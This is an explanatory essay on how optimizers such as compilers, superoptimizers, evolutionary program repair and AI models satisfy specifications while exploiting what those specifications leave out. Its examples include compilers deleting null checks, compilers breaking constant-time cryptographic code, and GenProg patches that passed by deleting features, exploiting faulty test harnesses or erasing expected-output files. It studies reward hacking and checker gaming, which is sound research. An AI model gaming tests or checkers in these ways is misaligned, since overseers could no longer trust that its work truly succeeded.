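# Optimizers that meet a specification and exploit what it leaves out

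## What a specification leaves open, and why a search uses it

An optimizer is any process that searches many candidate outputs for one that scores well or that a checker accepts. Examples include a compiler looking for faster machine code, an evolutionary algorithm that breeds circuit designs, and an AI model that keeps writing programs until one passes the tests. The specification is the set of written conditions an output has to meet, which may be a list of tests, a logical formula, or a measured score such as running time. The checker is the procedure that decides whether an output meets those conditions, such as a script that runs the tests or a program that verifies a proof line by line.

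Specifications never mention everything people care about. An output can therefore meet every written condition and still be slow, leak a secret, or work on only one machine. AI researchers call this reward hacking when it happens in a system that learns from a score, but it also happens in compilers, evolved hardware and computer-checked mathematics. One practical idea in AI safety is to give a powerful AI only problems whose answers a machine can check, and to accept only the answers that pass. How much safety this provides depends on what the checks leave open.

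*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer broadly enough to cover all these cases, as a function of a target to maximize, a starting probability distribution over outcomes, and a number k for optimizing power. At k = 0 the distribution stays as it was. As k grows, the average value of the target never falls, and in the limit the probability concentrates on outcomes whose target value is as high as possible. The definition places no condition on how the search works. The difficulty arises because it also places no condition on anything outside the target.

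### Sorting a list

In its plainest form a specification is a relation between inputs and permitted outputs. *The Vampire Diary* (2025), an account of a theorem prover that can also construct programs, gives the usual pattern: for every input x there exists an output y such that a given relation holds between the two. The slack is the set of different outputs that the specification permits. (If the checker is faulty, the slack is whatever the checker accepts, which may be more.)

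A reasonable-looking specification for sorting can leave a lot open. Suppose an optimizer must produce a program that returns a list, and the only condition is that the list is in non-decreasing order. For the input [3, 1, 2], this permits [1, 2, 3], but also [1, 1], [7] and the empty list, which has no elements to be out of order. A one-line program that ignores its input and returns the empty list passes for every input.

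Specifications with this kind of gap occur in practice. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, asked language models to write programs together with machine-checkable proofs that the programs met formal specifications. They read a random sample of their machine-translated specifications and found a handful that permitted trivial solutions, some because the translation had lost part of the original and some because the human author had left the specification incomplete. A proof checker would not reject a trivial program in such a case, because the program meets the specification as written.

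The well-known fix for the sorting specification is to also require that the returned list be a rearrangement of the input. *Syntheto* (2022), which presents a language for such specifications, writes the two conditions as `ordered(output) && permutation(output, input)`. For a list of numbers, exactly one output meets both conditions, so an empty list fails unless the input was empty.

Very different programs can still meet both conditions. One that tries every ordering until it finds a sorted one meets them, but 20 distinct elements have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orderings, and checking them all at a billion per second would take 77 years. Another program might fill the machine's memory, and a third might sort promptly and send a copy of the list to a remote server. Adding conditions of the same kind would not exclude any of these programs, because such conditions only relate the input to the returned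 list, while running time, memory use and network access are properties of the run itself. Limiting them requires a specification that can refer to steps, bytes or network calls.

*Model-Driven Synthesis for Programming Tutors* (2020) describes program synthesis as typically enumerating possible programs until one meets the specification. Which sorting program the search returns then depends on the order of enumeration. The user's preference among the qualifying programs has no effect unless someone has built it into that order.

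Missing conditions can be harder to spot than the one in the sorting example. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) tests whether AI models can turn a programming problem into a formal specification. One problem asked for pairs of numbers with no common factor, but a model wrote a condition that ruled out only pairs in which both numbers are even. A program could have returned the pair (3, 6), whose numbers are both divisible by 3, and still passed formal verification. Other gaps are deliberate. The standards for languages like C set no requirements for some program actions, which are called "undefined behaviour".

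### Four places where the gap can lie

When an accepted output turns out badly, it matters where the gap was, because the repairs differ.

The sorting program's running time and network traffic are omitted properties, which are features of the output that people care about but the specification leaves out. A misformalization, a formal statement whose meaning differs from the informal one behind it, is the same kind of gap. People can fix these gaps by writing more down, if they can think of what to write and the specification language can express it.

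A program can also have a hidden dependence, meaning that it is correct only because of something in its environment that the specification does not guarantee. The sorting program might work on a machine where nothing else modifies the list while it runs, but the same code may return garbage on a server where several processes share the list. Adding conditions on the returned list would not have helped, because the list was correct in every check. Testing in more varied environments might have helped, as might stating the assumption and enforcing it.

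A search can also exploit faults in the checker. A test script might compare lists by calling an equality function that the candidate program can overwrite. A candidate that replaces this function with one that always returns "equal" passes every test. Because the candidate does not meet the specification, improving the specification would not help, and the script has to be fixed instead.

Finally, a specification can leave out the effects of the search itself. An optimizer often has to run a candidate to find out whether it works. If the candidate deletes files, rejecting it afterwards does not bring them back. The search also uses electricity and machine time whether or not it finds anything. Conditions on the final output don't cover these effects, so controlling them requires limits on the search, such as running every candidate on an isolated machine.

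Other people have drawn the lines differently. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, collected 26 cases of surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them new accounts by the researchers involved, and they divide the failures of reward-driven training in two. Some systems exploit a flawed training signal, and some break constraints that the designers thought the environment imposed. The first group consists largely of omitted properties. The second can hold both hidden dependence and checker faults, which makes sense for an agent trained in a simulator, where one piece of software may supply the surroundings and also compute the score. With physical hardware the two come apart: a circuit can depend on the temperature of the room while every instrument that measures it works perfectly. (The collection is hand-picked. It is good evidence that such failures turn up across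 many kinds of machine learning, and no evidence about how often.)

### Why a search ends up in the gap

Slack does not have to be a problem. If most of the permitted outputs are fine, one drawn at random will probably be fine too. But an optimizer does not choose at random, and a small example shows the difference that makes.

Suppose a budget of 10 units is split between two goods, so that x₁ + x₂ = 10, and the true value of a split is √x₁ + √x₂, so each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The best split is (5, 5), with a true value of 4.47. If the score counts only x₁, the optimum is (10, 0), with a true value of 3.16.

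In a search that starts from (1, 9), worth 4.00, raising x₁ increases both the score and the true value until the division reaches (5, 5). After that, every increase in the score lowers the true value. Fully optimizing this score gives a worse result than choosing at random among the eleven whole-number divisions, which is worth 4.09 on average.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy prove a more general result of this type in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe and the danger comes from competence, so weakening the search is one possible remedy. They also note that most reward hacking in earlier literature was benign and that designers could typically fix it by modifying the objective.

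Russell (2014) observed in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some of the variables, a system optimizing it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the world has L attributes, and people's true utility U is continuous and strictly increasing in each. Physical limits take the form C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C is also continuous and strictly increasing in each attribute, so increasing one attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute i also has a minimum value bᵢ. The score is a continuous, strictly increasing function of only J of the attributes, with J < L, and the optimizer maximizes it within these limits.

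Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score is at its minimum in that state. If an unscored attribute were still above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free some room under the constraint, and using that room to raise a scored attribute would raise the score. The optimization would therefore not have finished. This argument holds even if the optimizer does not represent the unscored attribute or aim to harm it.

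Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that such a final state need not be bad, since the floor may be tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it can be made arbitrarily bad. For a utility level u, call the set of feasible states worth at least u the acceptable set. Suppose this set is compact (closed and bounded) for every u. Then for any u, any incomplete score of the kind described and any unmentioned attribute, a low enough floor on that attribute guarantees that full optimization ends at utility u or below. Conversely, if this guarantee holds for every such choice, the acceptable sets are all compact. Loosely, compactness means that going far enough in any direction leads somewhere either impossible or undesirable.

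The square-root budget cannot show this second result, because neither good can go below zero and the true value never falls below 3.16. The result appears if the second good is a cash reserve that can go into debt and the true value is −e^(−x₁) − e^(−x₂). The true value is then −0.013 at (5, 5), about −148 at (15, −5) and about −22,000 at (20, −10), and it keeps falling as the permitted debt grows. If the true value were x₁ + x₂, the compactness condition would fail, because the states worth 10 would extend along the budget line without end. Moving money from one good to the other would then leave the true value unchanged.

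How far this result applies to a real optimizer depends on the constraint. The model assumes that all attributes compete for the same limited resource, which is plausible for a budget or the area of a chip but much less so for an arbitrary pair of facts about a program. Even within the model, every gain in the score is a gain in true utility if the score is suitable and the optimizer has to leave the unmentioned attributes where they started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that keeping a large, unknown set of attributes unchanged is itself a hard problem.

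Cross and colleagues report a 2026 criticism by Neth that the theorem covers only scores that leave attributes out, when a score could include all of them in simplified form. They then show that including every attribute is not enough to prevent a bad outcome. With the original budget and a score of 1.01x₁ + x₂, both goods count almost equally, but the optimum is still (10, 0) because the score has no diminishing returns. Their general result applies to a bounded set of feasible states and concerns its frontier, the states from which no attribute can rise without another falling. Some score that increases in every attribute leads to an outcome worth η or less if and only if some point on the frontier is worth η or less. Their example is an agent that runs a restaurant kitchen and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but may still give up all of the satisfaction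 for more meals. The result establishes that such scores exist but gives no probability that a designer would end up with one, though the 1.01 example suggests that they need not look strange.

Besides trade-offs, a search can exploit errors in the score. Suppose a score M is the true worth G plus or minus some error. Picking outputs with very high M selects partly for worth and partly for errors that raise the score. Versions of this are known as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people optimize for it. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) classifies the cases by what happens to G among outputs with M above a threshold, as the threshold rises. In the harmless case, the score stays informative and G climbs to its maximum. But according to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), as extreme errors become more common relative to extreme worth,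 further optimization first becomes useless and eventually lowers the expected worth of the selected outputs.

Checker faults are a good example. Suppose a timer has a bug that makes it report a thousandfold speedup for one candidate program in a million. A search over ten candidates has about one chance in a hundred thousand of triggering the bug, but a search over ten million is nearly certain to trigger it and will then rank a program that triggers it first. A human programmer could use the same timer for years without anyone noticing the bug.

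### Properties that compete with the score, help it, or have nothing to do with it

The 2021 model's assumption that everything competes with everything is the one that most needs loosening, and economists had already loosened it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) considers a teacher who divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which no test measures. Write t₁ and t₂ for the two efforts, C(t₁, t₂) for what they cost the teacher personally, and C₁₂ for the amount by which a little more of one effort raises the cost of adding to the other. Their equations imply that when the school pays more for test results, t₂ changes at the rate −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²), where C₁₁ and C₂₂ are the rates at which each effort's own marginal cost rises. The denominator is positive, so the sign depends on C₁₂ alone. If the two kinds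 of teaching are substitutes, C₁₂ is positive and a bonus for test scores reduces effort on higher-order thinking. If they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus increases both efforts. If C₁₂ is zero, the bonus leaves t₂ unchanged.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage. When an important unmeasured task competes with the measured one, the best bonus for the measured task is smaller, and it can be zero even when the measurement is perfect.

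An optimizer doesn't dislike effort, but the same division applies if we replace the teacher's time with shared resources. Suppose the search is for the fastest program that sorts a list correctly. Saving memory can conflict with speed, because a program can often run faster by storing large tables, so we should expect the winning program to use a lot of memory. Scoring programs on speed helps somewhat to keep the list private, because sending a copy to a remote server takes time and the search tends to reject programs that do it. A correct licence notice in the program's comments doesn't affect speed.

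Only the first two kinds of property move in a direction predictable from the score. An unrelated property depends on the starting material and on chance in the search. If one candidate in a thousand has a wrong licence notice, independently of its speed, then the fastest candidate has a wrong one with probability one in a thousand, however long the search runs. Russell's "often" is therefore right for variables that share a constraint with the objective but too strong for others.

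Even this mild conclusion assumes an "efficient" optimizer, one that lowers unmentioned attributes only to free resources for the scored ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that without this assumption, an optimizer could in the worst case wreck an unmentioned attribute for a vanishingly small gain in the score, and the only safe policy would be to switch it off at once. They add the assumption to get a more useful answer, but real searches aren't guaranteed to satisfy it. A compiler pass or an AI model can change something for no gain at all, because the score doesn't penalize the change.

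A property can also move from one class to another. Deleting redundant steps makes a sorting program both faster and easier to read. Once those steps are gone, further speed usually comes from tricks that make the program harder to read, so a score that rewards speed starts to reduce readability.

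## Compilers and superoptimizers

A compiler translates source code into processor instructions and rewrites the program to make it smaller or faster. Its specification is that the new program must do what the old one did. Most compilers apply a long list of handwritten rewriting rules in successive passes. A superoptimizer instead searches for the shortest or fastest code equivalent to a given fragment. For both tools, the usual definition of "do what the old one did" is narrower than many programmers expect.

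### How a superoptimizer works

Massalin coined the name in *Superoptimizer* (1987), for a program that tried every sequence of instructions for a Motorola 68000 processor, starting with the shortest. It ran each sequence on a few test inputs and dropped it at the first wrong answer. Nearly all wrong sequences fail within a few tests, so rejecting one is quick, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with their length. With a hundred candidate instructions, there are 10⁸ sequences of four and 10¹⁴ of seven.

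One of Massalin's results computes the sign of a number x as 1, 0 or −1. A programmer would normally write this with comparisons and jumps, but the search found four instructions with no jumps. Register d0 holds x at the start, register d1 holds the answer at the end, and a one-bit flag X records a carry or borrow.

| Instruction | x = 5 | x = 0 | x = −5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add d0 to itself | d0 = 10, X = 0 | d0 = 0, X = 0 | d0 = −10, X = 1 |
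| Subtract d1 and X from d1 | d1 = 0, X = 0 | d1 = 0, X = 0 | d1 = −1, X = 1 |
| Replace d0 with 0 − d0 − X | d0 = −10, X = 1 | d0 = 0, X = 0 | d0 = 9, X = 1 |
| Add d1 and X to d1 | d1 = 1 | d1 = 0 | d1 = −1 |

Passing a few tests proves nothing about the other four billion possible inputs, so Massalin checked the programs that passed by reading them. Later superoptimizers use a solver for this check, which is a program that looks for values satisfying a logical formula or proves that none exist.

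Sampling also replaced exhaustive search. *Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2013) presented STOKE, which starts from a program and makes random changes, such as replacing an instruction or swapping two of them. It gives each candidate a score, where lower is better, that combines the number of wrong output bits on the tests with an estimate of running time. STOKE always accepts a change that lowers the score, and accepts one that raises it by Δ with probability e^(−βΔ), where β is a constant. With β = 1, a change that raises the score by 2 has a 14% chance of being accepted. This lets the search pass through incorrect programs to reach a correct one that is very different from the original. A solver then checks promising candidates on all inputs, and any input on which a candidate fails becomes a new test.

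*A Synthesizing Superoptimizer* (Sasnauskas, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes Souper, which works inside LLVM, the compiler framework on which the C compiler Clang is built. Souper takes a fragment of LLVM's internal code and uses the solver to build a replacement, first with no new instructions, then with one, then with two. At first, the replacement has to match the original only on particular inputs. A second query then checks whether any input makes the two differ. If none does, they are proven equivalent; otherwise, Souper rules out that replacement and tries again.

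One of the paper's examples is a function of an unsigned integer `a`. It adds 3 to `a` if the remainder when `a` is divided by 4 is 0, adds 2 if the remainder is 1, adds 1 if it is 2, and otherwise leaves `a` unchanged. It then returns the remainder when the new `a` is divided by 4. The result is always 3, so Souper replaces the whole function with `return 3`.

### What "equivalent" covers

The sign program overwrites its input, x, leaving −10, 0 or 9 in d0 in the three columns above. The specification allows this because it lists d1 as the only "live" output, meaning the only one that later code will read. If later code needs x, the specification must also list d0. STOKE checks equivalence on the registers and memory locations in such a list, while Souper checks the value of an expression and does not model memory.

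A superoptimizer accounts for speed only through its cost function, which can be wrong. When Sasnauskas and colleagues built LLVM with Souper, it found about 7,900 distinct optimizations, each provably equivalent to the code it replaced, and applied them 85,000 times. The resulting Clang was 4.4% smaller but about 2% slower. The researchers did not know why, because in that configuration Souper had only replaced variables with constants, which should not hurt performance.

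Ordinary compilers fail to account for the same things. D'Silva, Payer and Song point out in *The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* that language standards often don't specify a program's memory footprint, its use of the stack (the working memory of its active functions), its running time or its power consumption. Their examples are standard optimizations that researchers have formally proved correct, but the proofs model the program's state and not the state of the machine running it.

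### Undefined behaviour and the missing null check

The C standard leaves some behaviour undefined partly because processors handle the same operation differently. Shifting a 32-bit 1 left by 32 places gives 0 on an ARM processor and 1 on an x86 processor, so requiring one result would force the compiler to add instructions on one of them. Other undefined actions are programming mistakes, such as reading outside an array. Requiring a specific response to such a read would mean checking every array access.

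*It's Time to Get Serious About Exploiting Undefined Behavior* (Regehr, 2012) states the resulting rule that a compiler must preserve a program's observable behaviour, roughly its interactions with hardware and the operating system, in every execution with no undefined steps. If any step is undefined, the compiler need not preserve any of that execution's behaviour, even from before that step.

A case in the Linux kernel shows how this plays out. Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues (2016), in *A Differential Approach to Undefined Behavior Detection*, give a simplified version of the code, which took three steps in this order:

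1. Read a field from the record at the address held in `tun`.
2. Stop with an error if `tun` is null.
3. Write to an address that depends on `tun`.

Here `tun` is a pointer, which holds a memory address, and a null pointer holds zero. The programmer had put the first two steps in the wrong order, but the defect was mild. Address zero is normally unreadable, so a null pointer would crash the process at the first step. If an attacker had made address zero readable, the check would still have stopped the function.

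The compiler gcc removed the check. Reading through a null pointer is undefined, so in any defined execution `tun` is not null when the check runs. The test can therefore never succeed in those executions, and deleting it makes the program smaller without changing their behavior. Without the check, an attacker who could make address zero readable could gain privileges that the unoptimized code would have protected.

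Wang and colleagues built a tool called STACK to find code of this kind. For a piece of code e and an input x, let Rₑ(x) mean that the program reaches e, and Uₑ(x) that e has undefined behaviour. The compiler's assumption Δ(x) is that no reached code has undefined behaviour, so Rₑ(x) implies not-Uₑ(x) for every e in the program. STACK first uses a solver to check whether e is reachable for some x. If it is, STACK repeats the check with Δ(x) added. For the early exit in the kernel code, the second check requires `tun` to be both null and not null, so no input satisfies it. STACK reports code as "unstable" if it is reachable without the assumption but unreachable with it, on the theory that nobody deliberately writes a check that is redundant only under a subtle reading of the standard. It uses the same comparison to find expressions that can be simplified only under the assumption.

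Between July 2012 and March 2013, developers of the systems that Wang and colleagues examined confirmed and fixed 161 new bugs. Wang and colleagues also ran STACK on the 8,575 packages in the Debian Linux archive that contained C or C++ code. It gave at least one warning for 3,471 of them (40%). The 161 fixes are firmer evidence, because a warning is not a confirmed bug. Wang and colleagues also tried six such checks on 12 compilers and found that removing them was common, and not only in recent versions of gcc. A gcc version from 2001 already deleted the test `x + 100 < x`, which programmers use to detect overflow in a signed integer.

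Compilers rely heavily on undefined behaviour. Dahiya and Bansal (2017), in *Modeling Undefined Behaviour Semantics for Checking Equivalence Across Compiler Optimizations*, tested a tool that tries to prove that the output of gcc and LLVM is equivalent to the source. It succeeded 50% of the time when it ignored undefined behaviour and 81% when it accounted for it. But when Popescu and Lopes (2025), in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization*, stopped LLVM from exploiting various kinds of undefined behaviour, their whole-program benchmarks slowed only minimally overall on several processor types. Small improvements to the compiler or optimization across files could often recover the lost speed. This weakens the usual performance argument for these optimizations, at least for the categories they tested.

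### The copying order of memcpy

A library can also exploit what a specification leaves undefined. The C function `memcpy` copies a block of bytes from one place in memory to another, and the standard leaves the result undefined if the two places overlap. A separate function, `memmove`, handles overlap.

Suppose memory holds ABCDEF and a program copies the four bytes BCDE one place to the left. Copying from the front gives BCDEEF, as intended. Copying from the back first writes E over D, then copies that same E over C, and so on, ending with EEEEEF. Both results comply with the standard because the source and destination overlap.

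For years `memcpy` on common Linux systems happened to copy forwards, so it worked even in programs that wrongly used it to move data to a lower, overlapping address. In 2010 the maintainers of glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems, adopted a faster version for some Intel processors that could copy backwards. Adobe's Flash player then produced garbled sound for users of the Fedora 14 distribution. Flash depended on the copying order, and testing it against the old library could not have revealed this. The glibc maintainers later gave existing programs a version that tolerates overlap and reserved the faster one for newly built programs.

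### Erased keys and secret-dependent branches

In the kernel and in Flash, the programmer had broken a rule of the language. Some security losses happen to programs that break none.

D'Silva and colleagues describe a function that reads a cryptographic key, uses it, and then overwrites it with zeros so that an attacker cannot find it in memory. The function never reads the zeros. Such a write is called a "dead store", and compilers delete it because it takes time and cannot affect the result. Several researchers have proved that the deletion is correct by the compiler's specification, even though it leaves the key in memory.

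A related loss comes from inlining, in which a compiler copies the body of one function into another to avoid the overhead of a call. The inner function's secret variables may then stay in memory for as long as the outer function runs, even if a security audit assumed they would disappear when the inner function returned.

The other well-studied loss concerns running time. If a program does different work depending on a secret bit, an attacker who measures how long it runs can learn the bit. Cryptographic programmers write "constant-time" code, in which secrets don't affect which instructions run or which memory addresses they access. To choose between x and y without a branch, they turn the secret bit into a mask of all ones or all zeros and compute `(x & mask) | (y & ~mask)`. If x = 1010 and y = 0110, the mask 1111 gives 1010 and the mask 0000 gives 0110, and the processor performs the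 same operations either way.

Modern compilers recognise the pattern. In *Fun with flags*, Geimer and Maurice (2025) traced what LLVM 18 did to such code in the RSA encryption routines of BearSSL, a cryptographic library. The source reads every entry of a table and keeps one by masking. An LLVM pass called InstCombine replaces the mask with a "select" operation, which is harmless by itself because x86 processors have an instruction that selects without branching. But a second pass detects that the choice is the same throughout an inner loop, moves it outside, and turns it into a branch that skips the loop. When Geimer and Maurice turned that pass off, another, which makes code process several numbers at once, introduced a branch. With both off, a third replaced the selecting instruction with a jump, because the jump might save a memory access. The result was constant-time only with all three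 off. In a similar BearSSL routine for digital signatures, one pass happened to restore the original masking. The outcome depends on how the passes interact, so a programmer cannot tell from the source whether the compiled code will be constant-time.

Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how common this is. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor types, using versions of gcc from 5 to 13 and of LLVM from 5 to 18 at up to seven optimization levels. They then ran each program in an emulator with different keys and compared the instructions and addresses it used. They filtered out leaks already present in the source to isolate those the compilers introduced. Of 5,716 binaries, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access.

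The problems appeared in five of the eight libraries. One was HACL*, whose source code researchers had formally verified to be free of them. On RISC-V and 32-bit x86 processors, LLVM versions 13 to 15 replaced masks in HACL*'s elliptic-curve code with branches at every optimization level except the lowest. Newer compilers tended to cause more of these problems than older ones. Turning optimization off reduced the problems but didn't eliminate them.

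These percentages cover a grid of configurations, many of them old or rare, so 7.5% is not the chance that a given user's copy leaks. Some of the leaks may also be impossible to exploit, but the method can miss others because it compares only eight runs per test. The qualitative finding is solid, since Schneider and colleagues inspected many of the flagged cases by hand and found no false alarms.

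*Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?*, by Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz, reports a larger figure. They tested six compilers and found violations in 1,845 of 12,917 test cases and in 93 of 127 algorithms. Those counts overstate the compilers' share because they include code that was never constant-time, such as encryption routines that use secrets to look up table entries. Gerlach and colleagues also found evidence that BearSSL was sound, but they examined its ciphers and hash functions on x86, whereas the other two studies found failures in its public-key routines.

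In one case from Schneider and colleagues, the compiler made the code both less secure and slower. LLVM 15 turned an arithmetic step in the library Botan into a branch that skips a single XOR instruction when a secret bit is 0. XOR is so fast that skipping it takes longer than doing it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had to exclude this kind of waste by assuming an efficient optimizer.

### Why correct compilation can lose a secret

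Compiler correctness proofs usually show that the compiled program refines the source, which means that its set of observable behaviors P is contained in the set S that the source permits. The compiler may narrow the choices that the source leaves open, but may not add new ones.

Many properties that hold for S also hold for P. For example, "the program never prints a negative number" is a condition on single runs. If every run in S meets it, so does every run in P, because P contains only runs from S.

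Secrecy requirements usually take a different form. Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced, requires that secret inputs not affect what a public observer sees. We can't detect a violation from a single run. If a program took 12 cycles when the secret bit was 1, we can't tell whether its timing reveals the bit until we know how long it would have taken with a 0.

Suppose the source says nothing about time, and that an operation on a secret bit h may take either 10 or 12 cycles. Then S contains four runs:

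- h = 0 in 10 cycles, and h = 0 in 12 cycles
- h = 1 in 10 cycles, and h = 1 in 12 cycles

An observer who knows only this learns nothing about h from the running time, since either time is possible for either value of h. Suppose the compiler produces code that takes 10 cycles when h = 0 and 12 when h = 1. Both of its runs belong to S, so the refinement is correct. But the code leaks h, because the compiler removed the permitted runs that made the running time ambiguous, and anyone who measures 12 cycles now knows that h = 1.

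McLean showed in the 1990s that security conditions like this one are properties of a whole set of runs. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) gave the general class its name. Barthe (2026) notes in *Formalization of Security* that the notion of refinement used for compiler correctness does not preserve security properties.

A stricter version of noninterference does survive refinement. It requires any two runs with the same public inputs to look identical to the observer, and if that holds for a set of runs, it holds for every subset. But the source program above does not meet this condition, because the two runs with h = 0 already take different times. A programmer can rely on the condition only if the language specifies what the observer sees, and C does not specify running time.

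Compilers that preserve constant-time code therefore need an additional proof. Barthe describes the usual model, in which an observer sees every memory address the program uses and the outcome of every branch. The proof must show that whenever two runs of the source program look the same to this observer, the two corresponding runs of the compiled program do too.

Key erasure is easier to handle in principle, because "this part of memory holds zeros when the function returns" is a condition on a single run. The erasure failed only because the specification did not mention leftover memory. Barthe reports that researchers have extended the compiler for Jasmin, a language for cryptography, to overwrite the stack before a sensitive function returns, with a proof that covers attackers who can read the stack.

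### Who should fix it

Compiler writers have argued that their optimizations are legal and that programmers should fix what one compiler writer called "broken code". Programmers who disagree say that nobody who writes a safety check wants the compiler to delete it. Wang and colleagues quote one complaint about the compilers' "creative reinterpretation of basic C semantics". Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, also sided with the programmers over `memcpy`, arguing that a library should not break working programs, whatever the standard permits.

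The compiler writers are right about what the standard allows, but very few large programs manage to follow the advice to "avoid undefined behaviour". Regehr's post, which is partly a joke, reports that most of the programs in a standard set of speed tests executed undefined behaviour during an ordinary run. So did gcc and Clang, even when compiling an empty program. The standard would allow a compiler to replace any of these programs with one that does nothing. Compilers don't warn the programmer each time because, Regehr says, producing fast code and producing good warnings are almost separate jobs.

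Wang and colleagues want programmers to avoid undefined behaviour, compiler writers to be less aggressive, and language designers to leave less undefined. A compiler could, for example, turn `x + 100 < x` into a fast overflow check, which the standard also permits. The C++ committee had already defined one case, shifting a signed 32-bit 1 left by 31 places.

This dispute does not settle the security cases, because the code that erases a key or selects a value with a mask contains no undefined behavior. A programmer who followed every rule still loses the protection. For timing in particular, ordinary C has no way to state the requirement, so I think the fault lies mainly with the language.

 

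Each problem has fixes, but all of them have drawbacks. gcc has options that make signed overflow wrap around or keep null checks in place. According to Wang and colleagues, these options produce slower code, do not cover every kind of undefined behaviour, and may not work with other compilers. To erase keys, a programmer can mark a variable `volatile`, which requires the compiler to perform every write to it, or call a function such as Microsoft's `SecureZeroMemory`. D'Silva and colleagues object that programmers often misuse `volatile` and that compilers have sometimes handled it incorrectly. Programmers can also disable all optimization, but this can make a program five times slower.

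The easiest way to protect constant-time code is to switch off the compiler passes that break its constant-time property. Geimer and Maurice did this with existing compiler options and removed every violation that LLVM 18 and gcc 13 had introduced into the constant-time programs they tested. The average slowdown ranged from 0.4% to 3.3%, depending on the compiler and library, and was small compared with the variation between individual operations. However, their list of passes came from a limited set of programs, and a new compiler version can add another harmful pass. Writing the critical parts in assembly language avoids most of the compiler's passes, but programmers have to write and check those parts again for every type of processor.

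A more direct remedy is to let programmers state the requirement. *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, presents `__builtin_ct_select`, an operation that chooses between two values and must stay free of branches through every LLVM pass. Early tests showed little slowdown, and the protection held at every optimization level tested. Getting it into LLVM has been slow. Friedman (2025), reviewing the proposal *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time selection*, remained "generally skeptical of this approach". In May 2026 the test written for the operation was still failing in LLVM's automated checks of the proposal. The release notes for LLVM 23.1.0 do not list the operation, though the notes may not be complete.

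Other researchers enforce the property inside the compiler. *FreeSBee* (2026) adds a pass that does this, and its developers checked the result on AES encryption by measuring timing and analyzing the final machine code. They mainly considered branches and, to some extent, caching. Proofs give a stronger guarantee, and Barthe reports machine-checked proofs that Jasmin and a slightly modified CompCert, a formally verified C compiler, preserve constant-time code. Schneider and colleagues note that such compilers support fewer processors and produce slower programs than gcc and LLVM, and that developers rarely use them.

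## Programs synthesized from tests and formal contracts

The source program given to a compiler specifies the correct behaviour for nearly every input. A tool that repairs or writes programs usually has much less to work from, often a few dozen tests or a short formal contract, and any program that satisfies them counts as a success.

### Evolving a program until its tests pass

GenProg is a prominent tool for repairing C programs automatically. Its user supplies a faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test must fail, to expose the bug, and the passing tests represent the behaviour a repair should preserve. *ARJA* (2017), which presents a later repair tool, lists GenProg's three edits: it can delete a statement, replace it with another, or insert another before it. According to *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs in Java* (2018), GenProg copies statements from elsewhere in the same program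 rather than composing new ones. GenProg keeps a population of edited programs, combines the edits of pairs of them, and gives more offspring to those that pass more tests. The search succeeds when one program passes every test.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects accounts of what such searches found. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, using tests that checked only whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, the same trivial solution that the incomplete sorting specification allowed. In another project, the tests limited processor time, and GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because a sleeping program uses none.

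In a different set of experiments, researchers scored each evolved program by how closely its output matched the expected output stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly broken. Nothing had stopped one of them from deleting the text files while it ran, and the scoring code gave full marks when there was nothing to compare against, so the whole population benefited.

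### What GenProg's accepted patches did

Anecdotes can't show how common this is, but a reanalysis of GenProg's best-known results gives an idea. The tool's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, checked all 414 of the reported patches. They found that 304 gave a wrong output on at least one of the test inputs used to accept them. Of the other 110, which they call "plausible", only 5 were correct, and those 5 covered 2 of the 105 defects. (Some of the 105 were never bugs: 36 were deliberate changes of functionality.)

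The 304 passed because of faults in the checker. For the image library libtiff, 73 of 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with code 0 and never checked the image. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP, and the test harness ran it on the patched interpreter. The harness also discarded the part of the exit status that records a crash, so a patch that broke the interpreter badly enough to crash the script counted as a pass. Only 29 of the 196 PHP patches really passed.

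Of the 110 plausible patches, 104 in effect only deleted a piece of the program or made it return early. Often the failing test was the only one that used a feature, so removing the feature made the whole test suite pass. In libtiff, a check against integer overflow sometimes fired when it shouldn't. The tests included such a case but none in which the check was needed, and the patches removed the check. This reopened a security hole that let a remote attacker run code. Researchers call this problem patch overfitting. *Patch Quality and Diversity of Invariant-Guided Search-Based Program Repair* (2020) describes an overfitted patch as one that conforms to the tests but breaks requirements they do not cover.

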